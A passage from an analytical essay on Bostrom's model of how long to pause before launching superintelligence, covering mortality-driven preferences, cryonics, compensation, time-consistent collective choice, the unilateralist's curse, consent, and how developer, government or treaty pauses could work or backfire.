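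Medicine that helps everyone equally may not bring people's preferred dates closer together. If all three groups' mortality hazards halved today, the best dates would be 4.3, 15.3 and 19.1 years from now. Every group could wait longer, but the gap between the earliest and latest dates would grow from about 12 to 15 years (own arithmetic). To narrow the gap, doctors would need to concentrate on people who are close to death.

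### Longevity research and medical AI

Bostrom agrees that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks most people would accept it more readily than brain preservation, although expensive treatments might have little effect on the world as a whole. He also says progress has been slow so far. One commenter complained that he never estimates the chance of a breakthrough, though he acknowledges how much one would change his results.

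AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research. Another commenter argued that we need not choose between building superintelligence and giving up on ambitious medicine, because more limited AI systems could deliver large benefits. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough could come from such systems, or from specialised uses of a more powerful system that nobody has fully deployed. He doubts that a breakthrough would reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients worldwide. He considers effective anti-ageing therapy more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. Therapy that took decades to arrive would be too late for most of the 10-year group, 63% of whom would die within ten years in the model.

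Bostrom also concludes that if AI can speed up medicine before it becomes superintelligent, a pause should come as late as possible, so that patients benefit from the more capable systems. But those systems could also make the wait more dangerous. He mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a greater risk of war. If death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than to fall. A government that wanted to use medical AI to keep people alive during a pause would therefore have to control access to the dangerous uses.

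### Brain preservation

Cryonics means cooling a person's body or brain after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Some researchers propose preserving the brain with chemicals instead. If a successful launch led to the revival of preserved people, those who died and were preserved during the delay could still have the longer life.

A small chance of revival has about the same effect as a small cut in the death rate. If members of the 10-year group believed that preservation gave them a 10% chance of revival after a successful launch, their best date would move from 0.3 to 0.9 years. A 50% chance would move it to 7.2 years (own arithmetic, assuming that a failed launch also destroys everyone in storage). Preservation, unlike a new drug, would not have to cure anything before the launch.

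Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods preserve people well enough to be revived later, and have done so for decades. Yet almost nobody signs up. He calls the social obstacles formidable and notes that people may not want to leave their lives behind and wake up in another time. A commenter argued that anyone willing to gamble on superintelligence for a longer life should also find cryonics attractive, since its failure would kill nobody else.

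Low uptake limits how much preservation can ease the conflict over dates. A patient who thinks that revival is impossible, or that the person who woke up would not be her, still wants an early launch, and free preservation would not compensate her for the delay. Free preservation could help people who want it but can't afford it, and a serious research programme might persuade some doubters, but its backers would also need institutions that could keep people preserved for many years.

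### Who should pay?

Whether the old have a claim to compensation depends partly on whether delaying a cure harms them. Two commenters in the forum discussion disagreed about this. One said that anyone who stopped a cure from arriving before his cancer killed him would have harmed him. The other called the delay a forgone benefit, arguing that patients can sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer but not a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. The first replied that a government-imposed pause was more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The second eventually agreed that people who die suffer a harm, but held the disease responsible.

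The surgeon comparison leaves out the risk to everyone else. A government that stopped an operation because it might kill everybody in the hospital would not obviously wrong the patient. But it would be asking her to make a large sacrifice for other people's safety, and those people would owe her something even if stopping the operation was right. For the same reason, countries usually feed and house the travellers they quarantine.

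Compensation could also be owed the other way, depending on who is entitled to what. People who want an early launch would owe it to the young if the young are entitled not to face a launch risk without their consent, while people who want to wait would owe it to the old if the old are entitled to pursue a cure without interference. The Kaldor-Hicks test can't settle who owes whom, because it measures gains and losses from a starting point that it doesn't justify.

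The young may have a selfish reason to pay for treating the sick. Suppose the groups follow Nash's rule and superintelligence is launched immediately if they fail to agree. Halving the 10-year group's hazard would then give its members 64 more expected years each. Members of the 40-year and 60-year groups would gain 167 and 211, because the sickest people would no longer insist on such an early date. If failing to agree meant no launch, the 10-year group would gain the most, at 136 years, compared with 34 for the 40-year group and 60 for the 60-year group (own arithmetic). Everyone would benefit in both cases, so the healthy could fund the treatment without first agreeing that they owed it.

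People who gain from the delay and can afford to contribute should probably pay most of the compensation, which would exempt many young people. Developers could reasonably contribute too if they expected to profit from a safer launch. The money should go to people at high risk of dying during the wait, whatever their age. A fund for pensioners would exclude a twenty-year-old with a fatal illness, who has as much reason to want an early launch as anyone in the 10-year group.

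## Keeping to a collective decision as time passes

If a population votes today for a launch in 9.4 years, somebody still has to go through with it when the date arrives. By then some of the voters will have died, others will have come of age, and everyone will know more about the danger. The people in charge may prefer a different date.

### Would the answer always be "three more years"?

One commenter in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper suspected an infinite regress. Suppose births replace deaths, so that the people alive at any time have 40 years left on average. The commenter argued that if the formula gives a three-year wait this year, it will give the same wait next year and the year after, because it covers only the people alive at the time, and so the launch would never happen.

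The formula doesn't behave like this, because the risk falls during the wait. At the usual rate of safety progress, which cuts the risk by 10% a year, a person with 40 years left should stop waiting once the launch risk falls to 18.6%. That threshold stays the same as long as death rates and the pace of safety progress do. If the risk today is 25.6%, the formula gives a wait of three years. A year later the risk is 23.0% and the remaining wait is two years. The year after that it is one year, and the launch follows at the end of it (own arithmetic).

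The regress could still happen if safety progress kept failing to arrive. If researchers put the risk at 25.6% every year and always expected it to start falling by 10%, the formula would give a three-year delay each time. But they should eventually notice that waiting isn't reducing the risk. With no progress, a person with 40 years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 97%, so the regress would continue only if people kept wrongly expecting progress indefinitely.

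Rapid medical progress could also prolong the wait. For the wait to stay at three years, average remaining life expectancy would have to rise from 40 to 45.3 years within the first year, and by even more in the second (own arithmetic). If that happened, few people would die because of the wait.

### New voters

Bostrom raises a related worry in a footnote. The people with influence over the launch might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so prefer to wait decades. By then, a new cohort with its own reasons for delay may have taken their place.

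Suppose that in the three-group example, a person with 60 years left replaces each person who dies. The 60-year group then grows from a third of the population to half in 4.9 years, after which it can outvote everyone else. The majority's date moves from 9.4 to 12.7 years from now (own arithmetic).

The drift stops at 13%, because newcomers with 60 years left all have that threshold, however late they arrive. Once the risk has fallen that far, all three groups want to launch. The delay would be endless only if each cohort insisted on a lower risk than the one before. Longer lives could cause this for a while, and so could reasons the formula leaves out, such as liking the world as it is.

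The delay still matters a great deal to some people. In year 9.4, waiting until year 12.7 would give each member of the 60-year group another 15 expected years. Each member of the 40-year group would lose 17 expected years, and each surviving member of the 10-year group would lose 267 (own arithmetic).

The example exaggerates the speed of the change. Almost 5% of its population dies in the first year, compared with less than 1% of the real world's. Real people also age, which has the opposite effect. If the average voter had 35 years left when the population recalculated, the best date would be 8.3 years from today instead of 9.4. In the commenter's population, ageing and births balance, so the average stays at 40 years and the date doesn't change.

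Much of the drift is also predictable. The people who will reach voting age in the next 12.7 years are today's children. In the earlier example where children made up 30% of the population, counting them moved the majority's date to 12.7 years from the start.

Voters who expect a new majority to delay the launch may vote to launch before it takes over. If the young take over in year 4.9, members of the 40-year group would accept the delay, because they expect 896 years of life from a launch in year 12.7 and only 873 from one just before the takeover. But if the young were due to take over in year 8, a launch just before then would give the 40-year group 907 years, and the 10-year group would vote for it too (own arithmetic). The launch would then come earlier than the 9.4 years the majority originally wanted, because voters feared a late one.

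### Recalculating the sum

A planner who adds up expected years of life doesn't have this problem if nobody is born. In the three-group example, the sum is highest for a launch in year 5.9. If the planner repeats the calculation in year 3 for the people still alive, the best launch date is still year 5.9.

This works because today's calculation already allows for deaths. It gives less weight to what happens to the 10-year group after year 3, since only 74% of its members will live that long. At year 3, the planner who counts survivors therefore gives the group the same weight as the original plan did. The years that people have already lived are the same whatever the launch date, so they don't affect the comparison (own argument).

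Births change the result because the original sum did not include the newcomers. If a person with 60 years left replaces everyone who dies, and the planner always adds up the remaining years of everyone alive at the time, the launch moves from year 5.9 to year 7.4 (own arithmetic), so the delay is finite, as it is with voting.

### When some people are more impatient

The calculation so far has given a year of life in the distant future the same value as one now. If everyone discounted the future at the same rate, a different date would be best, but the planner would still stick to it. A more serious problem arises when people discount at different rates.

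*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple called Constantine and Patience. A benefit one day away is worth 0.5 of its immediate value to Constantine and 0.8 to Patience. Each further day reduces the value by the same factor, so neither would ever change their mind just because time had passed. They choose together by adding up their values.

Suppose they can each have 10 units of benefit today or 15 tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are instead a day later, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when the next day comes, they face the original choice and take the 10.

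The same thing can happen to a launch date. For two people with 40 years left who discount the future at 1% and 8% a year, the best dates are 10.1 and 13.9 years away, respectively. (Steeper discounting favours a later launch here because life afterwards is longer but no better. If it were much better, impatience would favour an earlier one.) A planner scores each person's prospects relative to an immediate launch that is certain to succeed, and adds the two scores. The best date today is 11.4 years away, but if the planner keeps recalculating in the same way, the launch doesn't happen until year 12.2 (own arithmetic). Today, the person who discounts at 8% hardly cares what happens in 11 years, so the plan mostly suits the other person. As the date approaches, she cares more, and her preference for a later launch moves the date back.

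Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem extends beyond adding up people's utilities. When people's discount rates differ, any collective utility function that respects every unanimous preference and is time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense must copy one person's preferences. They conclude that societies without a dictator must either find ways to commit themselves to their decisions or expect to reverse them.

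Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept the mathematics but think it shows something else. They separate three properties:

- Time consistency. If a plan is best today, it is still best to follow it tomorrow.
- Time invariance. Society ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity. At any one date, pushing two options back by the same amount doesn't change which is better.

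Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. On one reading, Jackson and Yariv showed that a group with mixed discount rates can't satisfy stationarity, and they found inconsistency only because they also assumed time invariance. A planner who gives up time invariance can stay consistent by multiplying each person's weight by that person's own discount factor each day.

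If Constantine and Patience begin with equal weights, their weights the next day are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. Waiting then beats taking the 10 immediately by 13.35 to 13, which matches their original plan. But Constantine's influence shrinks, and after ten days he has less than 1% of the total weight. In the launch example, the person who discounts at 8% would have 31% of the weight by year 11.4 (own arithmetic).

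The sum of life-years stays consistent for the same reason. A mortality hazard works like a discount rate, and the number of survivors in each group falls in exactly the proportion that Millner and Heal's weights require. Impatient people don't die off in this way, so a planner would have to reduce their weight deliberately (own argument).

Whether this is fair depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would treat the past as irrelevant and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. The launch is less clear-cut, since the impatient person has waited as long as everyone else and has not used up anyone's share. Still, both people may have made plans around the agreed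 date, which is a reason to keep it.

Millner and Heal's second example is closer to the problem of new voters. A country finds an oil field that will last for generations, and the citizens of each period decide how much to extract. They think each generation will probably apply its own views, whatever its predecessors intended. This is a prediction about politics, and they do not claim that generations ought to behave this way.

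Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose on behalf of groups with mixed discount rates. Three quarters of them favoured the present more strongly when the choice was immediate, and less than 2% were consistent. But Millner and Heal point out that the subjects made only one-off choices. Nobody asked them later whether they wanted to abandon a plan they had already begun.

### Fixing a date or fixing a risk

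A population that wants to settle the matter now could fix either the launch date or the highest acceptable launch risk. In the three-group example, the median voter would choose a date 9.4 years away or a risk limit of 18.6%. The two commitments lead to the same launch date if the forecast is right, but can lead to different dates if it is wrong. The table gives the expected years of life in that case for a person with 40 years left (own arithmetic).

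| What turns out to be true | Launch in 9.4 years | Launch at 18.6% risk | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk today is 20%, not 50% | 1,033 | 1,121 | 1,121 |
| Risk today is 95%, not 50% | 724 | 787 | 787 |
| Risk falls 5% a year, not 10% | 774 | 719 | 774 |
| Risk falls 50% a year, not 10% | 1,115 | 1,101 | 1,231 |

Fixing the risk level works better than fixing the date when people have misjudged the present danger, because the launch automatically moves to the right date. It works worse in both cases where they have misjudged the pace of progress. If the risk falls by only 5% a year, for example, the right threshold would have been 32%. Reaching 18.6% takes 19 years, and many people die waiting for an improvement that is no longer worth the delay.

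It might therefore be better to commit to a formula that sets the threshold according to the measured pace of progress. Voters might dislike the result, because the formula would allow more danger when safety research was going badly.

Neither commitment prevents the drift caused by new voters. When people with 60 years left to live become the majority, they can lower the threshold from 18.6% to 13% as easily as they can postpone the date.

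### Waiting for test results

Nobody would know the launch risk exactly, so using a threshold also requires a way to estimate it. In Bostrom's safety-testing model, the risk of the finished system starts at one of seven equally likely values between 1% and 99%, and safety work then reduces it. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. After each pass or fail, they update their beliefs about the system, and the decision-maker either launches or waits.

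Bostrom solves the model backwards, working out the best choice at the end of the period first and then at each earlier moment. This gives a policy for whether to launch under every combination of date and beliefs.

In one scenario the system is ready now, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. Without tests, the best plan is to pause for 6.3 years. With tests, the pause averages 4.2 years, ranging from 1.6 years for a system that started at 1% risk to 6.1 years for one that started at 95% or 99%. The average risk at launch is slightly higher with tests, rising from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the time saved is worth more than the extra danger.

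Tests can also lengthen the wait. In an otherwise identical scenario where the risk falls by 5% a year during the five-year stage, testing increases the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Testing raises expected utility in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%. He attributes the small gains mainly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and have low sensitivity.

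Bostrom concludes that the launch should depend on evidence instead of a date chosen in advance. Under such a policy, a population that delays the launch by a year because a test failed has kept to its decision, but one that delays after every test has passed has broken it. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the policy is public before the results come in. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

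### Learning while voting

A majority may also refuse to find out more, even when doing so would be useful. In 2010, the economist Bruno Strulovici modeled voters who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is good for some people and bad for others, and they learn which applies to them only by trying it. He showed that a group voting by majority experiments less than any member would if they controlled all future decisions, and less than would be best for the group as a whole.

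Suppose three voters are considering a year's trial of a powerful medical AI system. Each is equally likely to gain 2 units a year from it or to lose 3, and they all find out which at the end of the year. They then vote, by majority rule, on whether to continue for a second year.

Each voter loses half a unit on average in the first year, which serves as a trial. A voter who could decide alone whether to have a second year would continue only if the trial had gone well for them. That second year is worth 1 unit on average, so they would accept the trial. Under majority rule, the other two voters may stop after a trial that went well for that person, or continue after one that went badly. This reduces the average value of the second year to 0.375 units, which is less than the first-year loss, so all three vote against the trial (own example).

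This problem arises because people learn different things about their own gains. All voters would learn much the same thing from a test that shows whether a system would kill everyone, so such a test should cause less trouble. Strulovici found that the bias is smaller when voters' interests are closely connected. The bias matters more for a gradual launch, in which people would slowly discover who gets the new treatments and who loses a job.

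People can also block a short pause because they fear losing control over when it ends. All three groups in the example would benefit from waiting 0.3 years. But if the 10-year group expects a pause, once begun, to last until year 9.4, its members can expect 452 years of life, instead of 700 from a launch today. If their consent were required, they would refuse a pause of even a few months unless the others could promise to end it on time.

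### Binding later voters

The simplest way to make such a promise is to set a rule that makes the decision hard to change. In the example where new people replace the dead, the 60-year group makes up 61% of the population by year 9.4. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the date would therefore protect the original decision, but a 60% requirement would stop protecting it in year 9.1, a few months before the launch (own arithmetic).

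It isn't obvious that the first voters should have this power. They voted first only because of when they were born, and the newcomers will face the launch risk too. The best argument for binding the newcomers is that the surviving members of the 10-year group would lose far more from a postponement than the newcomers would gain. That argument depends on the date and on who is alive, so it can't justify every decision an earlier majority made.

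Commitment may also be needed to prevent procrastination. Bostrom compares the launch to a swim in cold water. Someone resolves to go in, but at the water's edge the unpleasantness is immediate and the benefit comes later. Bostrom thinks a population might likewise say "not today" each time the launch date arrived.

The temptation to postpone the launch would be strong because each short delay would look harmless when people agreed to it. For a person with 40 years left, launching one day after the best date shortens expected life by about seven minutes. A year's delay shortens it by 1.7 years, and ten years' delay by 111 years (own arithmetic).

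A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, would mean that a pause could continue only if people decided again to extend it. But the clause is a weak commitment if renewal is easy. The US Patriot Act of 2001 gave several surveillance powers an expiry date, and Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. A pause on superintelligence set to expire in year 9.4 would probably become permanent too if the 60-year group could renew it by a simple majority.

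A strict expiry date carries the opposite danger that the pause might end just after a system has failed its tests. The clause could instead end the pause on the set date unless the system failed tests that legislators had named in advance. This would make it harder to find a new excuse each year to extend the pause. However, Bostrom warns that sensible safety criteria could be difficult to specify precisely enough for a law.

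### Could a pause become permanent?

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without admitting it was permanent. He gives no probability, but even a small one would change the best launch date. If each year of waiting carried a 1% chance that the launch would never happen, the best date for a person with 40 years left to live would move from 9.4 years away to 6.9. With a 2% chance, it would be 5.1 years away, at a launch risk of 29% (own arithmetic). People who want a long pause therefore have a reason to convince others that it will end, since those others may otherwise push for an early and more dangerous launch.

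The interests in the three-group example can't explain a permanent pause, because everyone wants to launch by year 12.7. It would need another cause, such as a lasting stigma or an institution that nobody can overrule. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if it comes from practical technical judgement than from a mass movement against AI. An international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement would stop the work everywhere.

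Some commenters were less worried. One doubted that humanity would never build superintelligence, since even a repressive world order would probably collapse eventually. Another argued that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when there was a global consensus that the technology was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Requiring consensus could make the pause very long, because no test result would persuade the 30% of Bryson Gillette's respondents who chose "never", if they meant it.

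A pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up, whether or not anyone has promised to end it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, but he notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart. Such a lead would cover the 0.3 years that all three groups want, but very little of the 9.4 years that the majority would choose.

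## Who can start or stop a launch

A competitor who ends a pause by catching up has more influence over the launch date than most people would have in a vote on it. The power to act can decide the date, as a voting rule would, even if nobody chose to decide it that way.

Suppose each group in the three-group example controls a laboratory. If any laboratory can launch superintelligence alone, the 10-year group will launch in 0.3 years. If a launch needs all three laboratories, perhaps because each holds part of the system, the 60-year group will refuse to cooperate for 12.7 years. If any two can launch together, two of them will do so in 9.4 years, the date that also wins a majority vote.

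The more people who must support a launch, the later it comes. In the earlier population in which children make up 30%, and assuming somebody acts for them, a launch that needed the support of 20% of people would come in 0.3 years. If it needed 40%, it would come in 9.4 years, rising to 12.7 years at 60% and 14.1 years at 80% (own arithmetic).

If one person controls the launch, the date depends on that person's age and health. If both cared only about surviving, a ruler with 10 years left to live would launch in 0.3 years, while a company head with 50 years left would wait 11.2 years (own arithmetic). Young executives therefore have a selfish reason to wait, although profit or rivalry may outweigh it.

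Rivalry can even bring the launch forward to a date that nobody wants. Suppose two developers are run by people with 40 years left to live, who would like to launch in 9.4 years. Each thinks the other's system is five percentage points more dangerous than its own. If each expects the other to launch in 9.4 years, it will want to launch slightly sooner so that the system it considers safer comes first. Each can foresee this and will move its date earlier still, until both plan to launch today. Launching their own system today gives them 700 expected years of life, compared with 684 if the rival launches in a year. Both would prefer to wait, because launching their own system in 9.4 years would give them 910 (own arithmetic), but they would have to trust each other.

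### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can launch too early even if they have the same interests and no wish to beat each other. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can act alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether acting would do more good than harm. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful act will happen if even one person wrongly judges it beneficial, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

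The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been an example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to act. They are more certain that Thomas Austin was wrong to release rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he did because he thought a few could do little harm.

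If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them makes the mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of the paper's examples, the true value of the act is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

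The same thing can happen with a launch date. Suppose every developer wants to launch when the risk falls to 18.6%, which will happen in 9.4 years, but none can measure the risk exactly. Their independent estimates of the right date are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The table shows the average launch date under three rules, calculated for this report.

| Number of developers | Any one can launch | Majority must agree | All must agree |
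|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 5 | 7.0 years | 9.4 years | 11.7 years |
| 20 | 5.6 years | 9.4 years | 13.1 years |

With twenty developers, the average launch comes almost four years too early, when the risk is about 28%. The last column shows the same curse in reverse, when everyone has a veto. The most pessimistic estimate then sets the date, and each additional veto holder tends to delay the launch further. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and had to stay because one giantess refused.

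### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. This may remove the disagreement, but people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. AI developers might also be reluctant to show competitors how their systems work.

A second remedy needs no communication. Sensible bidders avoid the winner's curse by offering less than they think the item is worth. Likewise, a developer who is about to launch while everyone else waits should take the others' caution as a sign that its own estimate is too optimistic. In the example with five developers, each could add 2.3 years to its own best guess, and the launch would come in 9.4 years on average. If only four did this, the average would fall to about 8.5 years (own arithmetic), losing more than a third of the improvement. The developer who made no adjustment would also be the one most likely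 to launch.

People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the unilateralist's curse, since height is unrelated to optimism. They consider it more practical to obey existing laws and institutions, or to hold a majority vote among everyone able to act. People who can't arrange a vote could try to predict the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines.

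A vote among everyone able to launch would probably overrepresent optimists, because a company that thought superintelligence too dangerous might never have tried to build it and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether everyone affected should have a vote. They also see a case for excluding anyone who plans to ignore the result. Such a developer gives up nothing by taking part, while the others agree to be bound.

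The paper's most awkward problem is that history offers little support for its advice. Many people we now admire acted alone against the wishes of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession in its argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse partly offset this obedience.

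A stronger reply applies to superintelligence. A few great successes by people acting alone can make up for many failures, but only if society survives the failures. The historical record could not include an act that killed everyone, so we can learn little from it about how often acts that carry this risk would succeed.

### Asking for consent

Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy takes the decision away from the patient. Bostrom replied that she keeps the final say, but this answer works less well with eight billion patients, because somebody has to decide for the people who would refuse. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and accuses him of a "shockingly elitist mindset". That criticism is harsh, since the paper is meant to compare outcomes rather than to say who should choose, but a developer could not defend an actual launch on the same grounds.

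The strictest form of consent is unanimity, which would protect anyone who does not want to face the launch risk. It would also impose the delay on people who cannot wait. If the launch came in 12.7 years, 72% of the 10-year group would die of ordinary causes first. At the real-world rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 790 million people would die in that time.

Even so, requiring unanimity would lead to fewer deaths on average than letting the most impatient group choose the date. A launch in 0.3 years has a 48% chance of killing eight billion people, an average of 3.9 billion deaths. A launch in 12.7 years would kill about one billion on average, or 1.8 billion including the people who die waiting (own arithmetic, assuming the population stays at eight billion). So the deaths caused by delay alone don't rule out requiring unanimity, provided everybody eventually agrees.

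A rule that requires everyone's consent fails if somebody will never give it, because that one refusal would prevent the launch forever. Häggström prefers to require a solid majority, which avoids this problem, but a high enough threshold could also amount to a ban. If the 30% of Americans who told pollsters "never" meant it, and the same share of people elsewhere agreed, no launch could win more than 70% support.

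The date also depends on whether the launch or the delay needs consent. If everyone must agree to a launch, it happens on the latest date anyone prefers, but if everyone must agree to keep waiting, on the ground that people also die during a delay, it happens on the earliest. The usual reason for requiring consent to the launch is that a failed launch would kill people, whereas waiting would let them die of something else. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before launching, but it does not justify giving every individual a veto, because the people who die waiting have not agreed to the delay either.

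Most people affected by the decision would know little about it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would share the risk. They argue that she should in fairness get a share of the benefits too. More generally, they suggest that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them.

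Sharing the benefits with someone would give her a reason to consent, but it is not the same as asking her. A planner who gave her a longer life in return for a 50% risk of death today would improve her prospects but still make the choice for her. It would also be hard to get an informed answer from her, particularly if she had to compare an immediate launch with one in ten years.

Advanced AI might also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that consent might then count only if people had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian had approved the deal. An early vote on the launch date would come before the safety tests, while a late one would come when developers had the most persuasive systems. Voting on the acceptable launch risk instead would reduce the danger of persuasion,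 because people could vote before the safety tests.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This would give both scientists and the public a veto, so the ban would last until the later of their two dates. If the public waited for the launch risk to fall to 18.6% and scientists waited for 1%, the ban would last 37 years instead of the 9.4 that the public required (own arithmetic). The statement did not specify how to measure support or whether people in every country had to agree, and it was not binding.

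### Developers, governments and treaties

Bostrom discusses pauses by a leading developer, by a government and by international agreement. Each would give different people control over the date.

The leading developer's managers decide whether it pauses, along with any investors or employees who can put pressure on them. The public has a say only if the company chooses to listen. The decision doesn't bind other companies. Bostrom thinks a competitor might join the pause if the case for more safety work were very clear, perhaps with encouragement from the government. But every company that caught up would also have to agree to pause, and the pause would end if one refused. The managers of the least cautious company would then have more control over the date than the leader's managers.

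A government moratorium can bind every company in the country, but not companies abroad. If the leading companies were all in one country, its government could delay the launch for everyone until a company elsewhere caught up. In a democracy, voters' interests carry some weight in the decision, though the interests of people who are organised or well connected probably carry more. Foreigners' interests carry no direct weight.

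Governments also influence the date without meaning to. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Politicians might support or oppose these measures for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, but all three would probably slow AI down. A voter who wanted to protect jobs could therefore help delay the launch without having any view about its risk.

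A treaty would give weight to governments, and to citizens only as far as their governments represent them. It would bind the countries that joined if they could detect one another's cheating. Big countries would have far more influence than their populations alone would give them, because a treaty would not settle the date if a country that could launch on its own stayed out.

The effect of a veto depends on whether a resolution is needed to stop a launch or to allow one. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If the Council had to pass a resolution to stop a launch, the member most eager to launch could block the resolution. If countries had already agreed not to launch without the Council's permission, the most cautious member could block permission. The same veto power could therefore lead to either the earliest or the latest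 of the five governments' preferred dates (own argument).

A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. Bostrom imagines American and Chinese projects that are equally advanced as they approach dangerous systems. Neither could safely pause alone, but both governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. Such a deal would give two governments a say and bind their own projects, but a third country could undermine it if the pause lasted long enough for that country to catch up.

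All of these governments would have trouble acting quickly enough. Bostrom and colleagues note that countries usually take years or decades to work out international rules, while the arrival of superintelligence could require much faster decisions. A developer can decide to launch in a day, so unless governments had agreed in advance how to stop a launch, it would probably happen before they could respond.

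### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several concern bad timing. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse another when one would help. If campaigners' demands for a pause were ignored and no disaster followed, later warnings would be less credible.

A pause could also stop the wrong activities. Badly written rules might slow useful applications with paperwork without reducing the dangers. Research might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or continue in secret. An exemption for national security would shift the work towards the military, with more secrecy, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety research.

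Even a pause that everybody obeyed could make the eventual launch riskier. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden leap when it ended, and society would have had less experience with weaker systems. In an extreme case, ordinary consumer hardware would become powerful enough to run superintelligence before the pause ended, and no government could then control it. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to dangers from existing AI and other sources that more advanced AI might have reduced.

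The remaining dangers are political. An economic slump during the pause could make people more hostile to one another, and countries might accuse each other of cheating. Some campaigners might turn to violence. AI companies might respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside. Drawing attention to the technology's strategic importance could speed up the race between countries.

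Preventing one of these problems can make another worse. Tight global enforcement would make it harder to cheat or move research abroad, but Bostrom fears it could lead towards a totalitarian world. Looser enforcement would reduce that danger but leave development to whoever was least willing to cooperate.

He accepts that failed campaigns can also do good. Governments might spend more on safety research because it seemed a moderate alternative to a pause, and people might prepare more seriously for superintelligence. He gives no probabilities for the harms or the benefits, so the length of his list does not show that a pause would be a mistake.

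Bostrom's critics have mostly attacked his assumptions rather than answering the list item by item. Häggström thinks the greater danger is that policymakers will treat the paper as a reason to hurry. Habryka expected that without AI, people would soon develop other, much safer technologies, which would help humanity govern itself better. He thought it quite unlikely that superintelligence would never be built. Another commenter thought a global pause would be difficult but feasible, and noted that waiting several years is best under many assumptions in Bostrom's models. This commenter was pessimistic about what would follow, because a pause on AI would not stop other dangerous technologies from advancing or give the world more competent leaders.

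These replies weaken the case against trying to pause, but they don't show that any particular pause would work. The table shows how likely a failure would have to be before a pause became worse than launching today. It assumes a person with 40 years left and a pause that would otherwise reduce the risk by 10% a year (own arithmetic).

| How the pause fails | Highest acceptable chance, one-year pause | Highest acceptable chance, 9.4-year pause |
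|---|---|---|
| The launch risk stays at 50% | 76% | 60% |
| The launch risk rises to 60% | 25% | 46% |
| The pause becomes permanent | 7% | 24% |

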